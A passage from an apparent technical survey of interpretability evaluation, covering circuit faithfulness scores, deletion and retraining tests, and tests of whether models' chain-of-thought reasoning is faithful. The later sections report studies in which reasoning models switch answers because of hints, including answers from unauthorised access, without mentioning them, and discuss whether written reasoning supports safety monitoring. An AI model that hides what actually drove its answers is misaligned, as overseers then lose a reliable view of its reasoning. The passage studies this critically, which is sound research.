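f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here *m* measures performance, often as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. *m*(*N*) is the full model's performance, *m*(*C*) is its performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and *m*(∅) is its performance with everything ablated. If the replacement activations come from a corrupted prompt, *m*(∅) is the performance in the corrupted run.

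Suppose *m* is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". On the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", *m* is −1. On the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", head P adds 3 to that value, head Q adds 2 and head S subtracts 2, so the full model's performance is 2.

| Circuit | Performance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and S | 2 | 100% |
| P and Q | 4 | 167% |
| P | 2 | 100% |
| P and S | 0 | 33% |

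The circuit with P and Q scores 167% because it leaves out the head that opposes the right answer. P alone scores 100% even though it leaves out two active heads, because their effects cancel.

A score of 100% therefore means that the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference, as *MIB* states. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) goes too far when it takes this score to mean "identical behavior". A circuit with this score might still give a third city the highest logit.

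*MIB* plots the score against circuit size and computes two areas, which treat scores above 100% differently. The area under the curve measures how well circuits perform, so a score of 167% is better than 100%. The area between the curve and the 100% line measures how far circuits depart from the full model in either direction, so the same score counts as an error.

Averaging over prompts can hide further differences. Suppose *m*(∅) is 0, the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both pairs average 2.5, so the score computed from the averages is 100%. But the circuit scores 50% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, and averaging those percentages gives 175%.

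### One circuit with many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored several published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The best known is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts that contained three unrelated names. The table shows the results when Miller and colleagues changed parts of this procedure.

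| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the replacement activations over more prompts | Higher |
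| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The change from components to connections is the biggest problem for the original claim. The original paper described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test keeps every connection between two heads in the circuit, including connections that aren't part of the proposed circuit. The 87% is therefore the score of a larger circuit than the one proposed.

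Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, because the score then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average, since this circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Another circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% when the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Those activations insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the 0% doesn't refute them.

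Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they share the name "faithfulness".

### How the ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues also studied a small transformer whose weights come from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only token positions to an attention head. These positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact, but zeroing deletes them and breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

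Earlier researchers had graded three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods relied on resampling or approximations to it. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit instead, and adapted two of them to ablate connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The methods had scored poorly because the original reference circuit was defined by a different counterfactual from the one they tested.

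Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". In their view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the GPT-2 circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and averages over similar prompts if they take it for granted that the model outputs a name and want to know how it picks the right one.

This is a good account of the choice between zeros and averages, but it doesn't justify every difference in the table. Averaging over too few prompts is an ordinary error, because it gives a noisy estimate of the intended replacement value. If a circuit is a set of connections, ablating whole heads tests the wrong circuit, whatever the task.

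### Whether a circuit belongs to one task

A circuit can score well simply because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's components with a fast approximation to patching and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components in at least half of these lists. They measured consistency as the share of an example's list that was also in the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They did this with two approximations, EAP-IG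 and RelP, first for attention heads and MLP blocks and then for individual MLP neurons.

| Units | Ranking method | Consistency (median) | Specificity, zero ablation (points) | Specificity, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

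Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, because ablating another task's circuit hurt a task nearly as much as ablating its own circuit. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but they covered only a small fraction of what mattered on any one example.

The results under mean ablation matter because zeroing a component also deletes its constant output, which alone could make a circuit look unspecific. Li and Subramani averaged over corrupted prompts from the task they were testing, which preserves most of that constant output, and the pattern hardly changed.

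Circuit size better explains part of the result. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for a single addition problem contained an average of 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably make it fail at any task, so specificity could hardly have been high. RelP selected fewer MLP blocks in the two Gemma models, and with zero ablation, specificity there was about 13 points.

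Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one of them used. Even ablating the unshared components usually damaged other tasks about as much as the task that used them. The exception was addition, where ablating the unshared components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Unlike the other neuron circuits, the one for indirect object identification could be ablated without changing accuracy. A similar experiment with SAE latents suggests why. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred across examples did not hurt performance, but ablating each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that determine the name differ between examples. A circuit built from what the examples share can therefore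 miss the components that perform the task.

The ranking method affected the circuit more than the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical circuits). Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits separately on different variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the variants can rely on different mechanisms, although an unreliable search could produce some of the failures.

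### Many circuits with perfect scores

Even a perfect score may not single out one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this in a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that the researchers could run every possible circuit on its own, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly. Each of these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

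Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Any two different circuits count as separate explanations, even if they differ only by one idle connection. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the paper's experiments either.

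The problem also occurs in a real language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name higher on every prompt. The researchers also found a circuit with three connections, and when they banned any one of the three, they still found other good circuits.

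Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits coexist in the model's normal operation, rather than being backups that activate only after an ablation, but their own figures leave this uncertain. Deleting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Like distributed alignment search, this search may find circuits that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

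*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites other evidence of real redundancy from a study of Llama-2 7B, in which several interchangeable pathways wrote the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. In such a case, calling any one pathway "the circuit" would be wrong even if its score were perfect.

Extra counterfactual tests can narrow the set. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with an OR gate whose two components, A and B, both copy a binary input *X*. The test sets units outside the circuit to 0, then sets one unit to 1 while *X* is 0 and compares the circuit's output with the full model's.

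| Circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits score perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest would be a mistake, because only the largest contains both pathways. The extra tests rule out the two smaller circuits.

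If researchers keep the earlier tests, adding new ones can never increase the number of explanations that pass them all, but more than one may still pass. In the small network with 85 perfect circuits, the researchers also tried matching its units to the variables of two proposed algorithms. They found 159 matchings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Méloux and colleagues knew which units to set in the example with A and B, but they regard finding the right tests for a large network as an open problem. Until a test separates the candidates, a researcher can report that each of several circuits is sufficient under the stated ablation.

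### Deleting the most important inputs

Researchers often grade input attributions with a deletion test. They remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. An insertion test starts with an uninformative input and adds the top features back. Two common versions for text are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

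sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top words)

Here *f* is the model's confidence in its original answer. Good attributions should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words lowers confidence, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should maintain it.

Most training sets contain nothing like a photograph with grey holes or a sentence with half its words missing. A fall in the model's confidence may therefore reflect how unusual the input is as well as how important the deleted part was.

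Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state the problem more precisely. For a given trained model, the change to the input must have caused the fall, since nothing else changed, but it matters why the model responds to the altered input as it does. In their example, a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing each word with a special mask token. The training data for this task never included that token, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

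Suppose two models from different training runs both give "wonderful" a 95% chance of being positive, but one gives the mask token 50% and the other gives it 90%. The word's comprehensiveness is 45 percentage points in the first model and 5 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "wonderful".

The choice of replacement also matters. On sentences from film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy when Hase and colleagues replaced random words with vectors of zeros than when they used mask tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues chose vectors of zeros as their reference for text.

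### Retraining after deletion

One response is to retrain the model on the altered inputs, so that they are no longer unusual. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They delete from every image the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, train new models on the result, and measure how much accuracy falls. They repeat the training five times for each method and level of deletion.

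ROAR measures what a new model can learn without the deleted pixels, whereas a deletion test measures how the original model responds without them. In the earlier example, the model uses *x*₁, and *x*₂ is an exact copy of it. Deleting *x*₁ doesn't lower accuracy after retraining, because the new model can use *x*₂ instead. ROAR would then grade a correct attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

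Another problem appeared when *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. The best-scoring methods had smooth maps, and smoothing the paper's own map raised its score to about their level. This may be because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near copies of one another. If scattered pixels are deleted, a new model can recover the information from their neighbours, but it can't if a whole patch is deleted. A method can therefore improve its score by blurring its map, without revealing anything more about the original model.

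A later test, ROAD (remove and debias), avoids retraining. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports that it uses 99% less computation. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

Hase and colleagues instead change the model's training. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label but at least half of its words removed at random, so that the model learns how to respond to incomplete text. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete text. It also removed nearly all the differences between ways of replacing words.

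The new training also changed the explanation scores. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers tried many random sets of words for each example and kept the best. With ordinary training, these sets had an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, meaning the model was slightly more confident after losing at least half of the words. Integrated gradients did much worse, at 43.8. With the new training, the random search scored 15.4. Hase and colleagues explain that unusual inputs make it easier to find fragments that push a model's confidence to an extreme. Much of the random search's success with ordinary training had therefore come from finding such fragments.

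This remedy makes deletion a fairer test for models trained this way. It can't do the same for an existing model, because retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different words.

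## Tests of whether stated reasoning is faithful

Researchers also evaluate explanations that models write themselves, such as the reasoning, called a chain of thought, that many language models write before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the input also includes the question, so a model could work out the answer internally and write plausible steps that it didn't follow. The target question is whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

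### Three tests and their origin

| Test | What the researcher does | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a hint to the prompt | How often the reasoning mentions the hint, among runs where the answer switched to the hinted option |
| Truncation or corruption | Cuts the reasoning short, adds a mistake or replaces it with dots | How often the answer changes |
| Step editing | Changes one number in the reasoning, or the activations at that number | How often the next step changes to match |

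Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They biased prompts either by making (A) the right option in every worked example or by having the user suggest a random answer. Biasing the models towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations for biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

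One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without biased examples, Claude reasoned that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and answered "plausible". When the examples favoured answer (A), "implausible", Claude reasoned that the phrase isn't common in soccer and chose (A).

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced the truncation and corruption tests. Lanham and colleagues cut off a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. When they instead added a mistake to one sentence and let the model continue, the eight tasks ranked in almost the same order. On seven of the eight, a 13-billion-parameter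 model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They concluded that larger, more capable models write less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

An unchanged answer has other explanations. On the easiest science questions, the large model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so truncating the reasoning could hardly change its answers. This shows that the reasoning was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it, just as neither input to an OR gate is necessary when both are on. The comparison of model sizes has the same problem, because a larger model can answer more questions without written steps.

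The model may also recompute what the researcher removed. In one of the algebra problems, 30% of people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find the percentage of all people who own at least four. If a researcher cuts the reasoning before the multiplication, the model may multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally and still answer 7.2%, even if it copied that figure from its own text in the full run. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness and acknowledge that they had no independent record of the model's reasoning.

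### How often models mention a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning increased the use of hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

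Young tested 12 open models on 498 exam questions with the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. One kind, which reordered the options, changed too few answers to analyse. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the other five, as judged by two methods.

| Hint | Answers changed | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|---|
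| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed.

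The two judging methods measure different things. The keyword search counted any reference to the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that includes "the professor thinks it's B, but let me check" would pass the keyword search but might fail the other test. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports that switching judges moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh of the 12 models. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67.

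Even with a single judge, the models' scores come from different sets of questions, because the test includes only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, hints switched 20.2% of answers for the least susceptible model and 44.6% for the most susceptible.

### Disclosure and causal role

If a model doesn't mention a hint, its stated reasoning is incomplete, but the written steps may still have affected its answer. In the Rooney example, the bias may have led Claude to write that the phrase isn't common in soccer, and that sentence may then have led it to answer "implausible". *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can influence many such choices during reasoning, each of which looks sensible to a reader.

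In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the stated reasoning about Rooney changed along with the answer, so the bias could have acted entirely through that reasoning. Another online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, instead describes the experiment as roughly holding the reasoning constant while the bias changes the answer, which would mean that the bias bypassed the reasoning.

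Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested this possibility in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They were replying to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first circulated in 2025 and argues that nobody should rely on written reasoning as an explanation without further checks.

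They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt *x* and reasoning *c*, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning it produces. Then

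direct effect = E[p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)]

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the reasoning written without it, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning written with it. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three tasks, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger.

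This is good evidence that reasoning can transmit a hint's influence without disclosing the hint, but weaker evidence that the reasoning shows how the model chose its answer. A model might choose B because of the hint and then write an argument for B. Pasting that argument into a prompt without the hint would still make B more likely, so the indirect effect would be positive even though the model wrote the argument after choosing B.

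Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. They take the rise with more samples as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, whatever the reason for the omissions. Extra samples made little difference for two other kinds of hint, and they cite this as evidence against random variation. However, extra samples would also make little difference if each response had a close to zero chance of mentioning the hint.

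*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without planted hints, and found that even models trained to reason at length were not entirely faithful.

### Clues that require written working

A model can understand a hint such as "the professor thinks it's B" without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used clues that are harder to decipher in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It first repeated Anthropic's hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within error. It then gave three models maths questions they had failed ten times out of ten, along with one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues required calculation, such as adding 4,002 to the length of a phrase.

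METR counted reasoning as strictly faithful only if it acknowledged the clue. A relaxed definition also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7. This reasoning fails the strict test because the model invents a source, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation that gave 23.

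The models were not reliably faithful by the strict definition, even on complex clues. By the relaxed definition, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues the models could not use without written reasoning. METR checked only the runs that a judge model had flagged, so it would have missed any failures the judge passed. The models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use clues reliably. That prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

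METR argues that safety monitoring needs reasoning informative enough to reveal what a model is doing, even if it leaves things out. A detector that saw the question and the model's output, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of runs in which the model used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it didn't. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the model often didn't mention them. The model could solve the questions in the comparison runs without a clue, but not those in the clue runs, so the difference in difficulty may have helped the detector.

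These results are encouraging for efforts to detect plans that are too complex for a model to carry out without written reasoning. They are less informative about simple influences, such as a tendency to please the user, which can affect a model's answer without any written reasoning.

### Editing one step of an addition

Step editing tests a particular line of the reasoning. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. They put its reasoning for 256 problems into a standard form, which for 111 + 435 is "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

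Changing the second "511" to "611" made the model's next result 641 in only 21.1% of problems. Across the five steps tested, the model followed such edits 39.3% of the time on average. The usual interpretation would be that the model mostly ignores its written steps.

Further experiments suggest that the edit itself caused much of this. Changing one "511" makes the text contradict itself, because the other copy remains. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies, the model followed the edit every time. They also patched the edited number's activations into one layer at a time. The model tended to follow the edit when they patched layers 5 to 19, but mostly kept the original result for earlier or later layers. They suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then relies less on the edited number.

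To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other problems, with and without edits, and forced the model to use those patterns on the edited text. An attention pattern determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.

| Attention pattern | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from problems with an edit | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from problems without an edit | 73.3% |

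Holding the attention pattern fixed made the model follow the edit more often only when the pattern came from unedited problems. The same written step can therefore appear mostly unused or mostly causal, depending on the test. The shift resembles the response of backup components to an ablation, though here a single wrong digit is enough to trigger it.

The 73.3% comes from combining a text containing an error with attention from texts without one. The model would not normally reach this state, so the figure does not measure ordinary reliance either. The task is also easy enough for the model to do without written steps, and most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern.

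Kang and colleagues also let the model continue writing after an edit, as Lanham and colleagues had done after adding mistakes. In 44 of the 60 continuations they read, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 14, it reached the right total by inventing an extra step or ignoring what it had written. The error carried through to the final answer in only 2. A score based on changed answers would count 58 of the 60 as signs that the reasoning didn't matter, although the model had openly responded to the error in 44 of them. Kang and colleagues caution that some corrections may be rationalisations by a model that already had the right total.

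### Whether the tests rank models alike

Different faithfulness tests can rank the same models differently. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on exam questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the DeepSeek model. Qwen also ranked higher on how well another model could predict its answer from the reasoning alone, and on how sensitive its answer was to small changes in the reasoning. But blocking the answer's access to the reasoning changed Qwen's answer probabilities less than the DeepSeek model's, so Qwen ranked lower on that test.

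Jia and colleagues treat the ranking by acknowledgement as correct and conclude that the blocking measure is unreliable. But Qwen may disclose hints more often while depending less on its written reasoning. Their framework allows for this, because they treat containing the relevant information and affecting the answer as logically independent properties. The comparison also covers only two models, which two unrelated measures would rank in the same order half the time.

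Zaman and Srivastava found a similar conflict when they added a test that makes a model unlearn one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. The two small Llama models generally passed this test more often than the test that replaces reasoning with dots, while Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern.

The tests also disagree about individual answers. On logic questions given to Llama-3.1-8B, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between its own measure and existing ones. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures to written explanations from four models. In one dataset, the measures disagreed on an average of 48% of items, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

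Faithfulness measures agree much more when they use the same edit and differ only in how they score its effect. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the change in the answer correlated with one another at 0.67 or higher for every edit. The choice of edit therefore seems to matter more than the choice of score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, examines whether training a model to do better on one faithfulness measure also improves others. It concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable.

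## How to report what was measured

Researchers use words such as "faithful" and "circuit" for the results of quite different experiments. To judge a claim, readers need to know what the researchers changed, what they measured and why the result supports the conclusion. In May 2026, Lin and Liu audited how often interpretability papers explain this last point and proposed a norm for reporting it.

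### An audit of published claims

In Lin and Liu's first audit, one person searched the main text of ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score supported it. Three others did the same with caveats. The other two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, separated the score from the assumptions.

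Two people then coded 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions in any of them, and 19 to 26 of the papers had a validation score instead, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements. The lower count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published critiques of patching have made its users more careful, although these groups are very small.

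Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling them at random, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. More seriously, the coders of the 30 papers saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. Lin and Liu call this their robust finding, but only the ten-paper audit gives it much support.

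The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 for whether a score had replaced the assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement about disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly. But unclear coding rules or abstracts with too little information could also have caused that disagreement.

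### The assumptions behind each method

Lin and Liu borrow their norm from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect usually explain what would make the claim valid. They ask authors to do five things:

- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
- Name the strategy that connects the evidence to any causal claim.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
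- Test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
- Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They also provide templates that list the usual assumptions of particular methods and what would count against those assumptions. The table summarises the gaps they identify.

| Method | Score usually reported | What the score leaves untested |
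|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | Whether the effect used a dormant or parallel pathway, and whether the circuit is complete |
| Steering with SAE latents | Change in behaviour | Whether the latents are the model's own basic features |
| Distributed alignment search | Interchange accuracy | Whether the search found a real match or created one |
| Probing followed by ablation | Effect of the ablation | Whether the ablation removed the whole concept, and whether the concept is in one place |

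"Interpretability in the Wild" would have had to state two assumptions, that its GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects included every pathway for the task and that patching didn't activate others. Readers would then have known that backup heads and alternative circuits could undermine the claim.

However, the norm treats all causal claims alike, and some need far fewer assumptions than others. Méloux and colleagues point out that when a researcher fully specifies the model and the edit, the effect of that edit has one correct value. The difficulty begins when the researcher concludes that the mechanism is located in the edited component. The claim "Zeroing these heads lowers the score on these prompts" requires working code and a fair sample of prompts, but not a complete circuit. Authors can therefore defend the claim about where the mechanism is located, or report only the effect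 of the edit.

*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar disclosure, called a mechanism card, in which researchers also state what their assumptions leave undecided. If several mechanisms fit the evidence, they should report all of them, not just one. A paper on the small network with 85 perfect circuits would have to report all 85, or at least what they have in common.

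### Comparing a finding with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (December 2025), who named their paper after the salmon, propose a general check for similar errors in interpretability. A researcher first chooses a statistic for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. They compute it for the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on *B* copies with random weights, because a flexible search can find a good fit almost anywhere. The *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), where *k* is again the number of random networks that do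 at least as well as the trained one. This is the general form of the *p*-value used for the BERT probes. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold.

The BERT experiment used 20 random networks, so its *p*-values couldn't fall below about 0.048. But it tested each of BERT's 12 layers, and the simplest correction for that divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, which gives about 0.0042. A *p*-value that low requires at least 239 random networks, so the part-of-speech results that passed at the 5% level could not have passed with this correction. The salmon analysis lacked the same kind of correction. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network would also correct for the number of layers, and it would require fewer random networks.

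The kind of randomization determines what the test can show. Randomizing every weight tests whether training contributed to the result. When Méloux and colleagues probed for the locations of places, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the later layers, which tests whether training the later layers contributed. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the labels are related to the activations.

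Méloux and colleagues call passing "a very low bar" because it rules out only the possibility that random computation would fit as well. Many wrong explanations also fit a trained network better than a random one. For example, the two GPT-2 circuits that share only 96 connections would probably both pass, so passing wouldn't justify calling either one "the circuit".

A description can also fail the test and still be correct. A random network has a mechanism too, and a correct description of each network could fit that network perfectly. In that case the high score is accurate for the trained network, but it isn't evidence that training produced what the researcher found.

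### Error bounds for an intervention

A confidence interval shows how precisely a researcher has measured an effect, which random networks don't. An ordinary interval is valid only if the researcher decides the number of tests in advance, but people often look at results as they arrive and stop when the number looks good. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

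The simplest version divides the permitted chance of error, δ, among all possible sample sizes. After *n* tests of a score between 0 and 1, the margin of error is

bₙ = √[log(2/δₙ)/(2n)], where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The values of δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that any interval ever misses the estimand is at most δ. With δ at 5%, the margin after 2,000 tests is 0.070, more than double the 0.030 it would be if the researcher had fixed the number of tests in advance. A more complicated version that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the margin to about 0.005 in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2.

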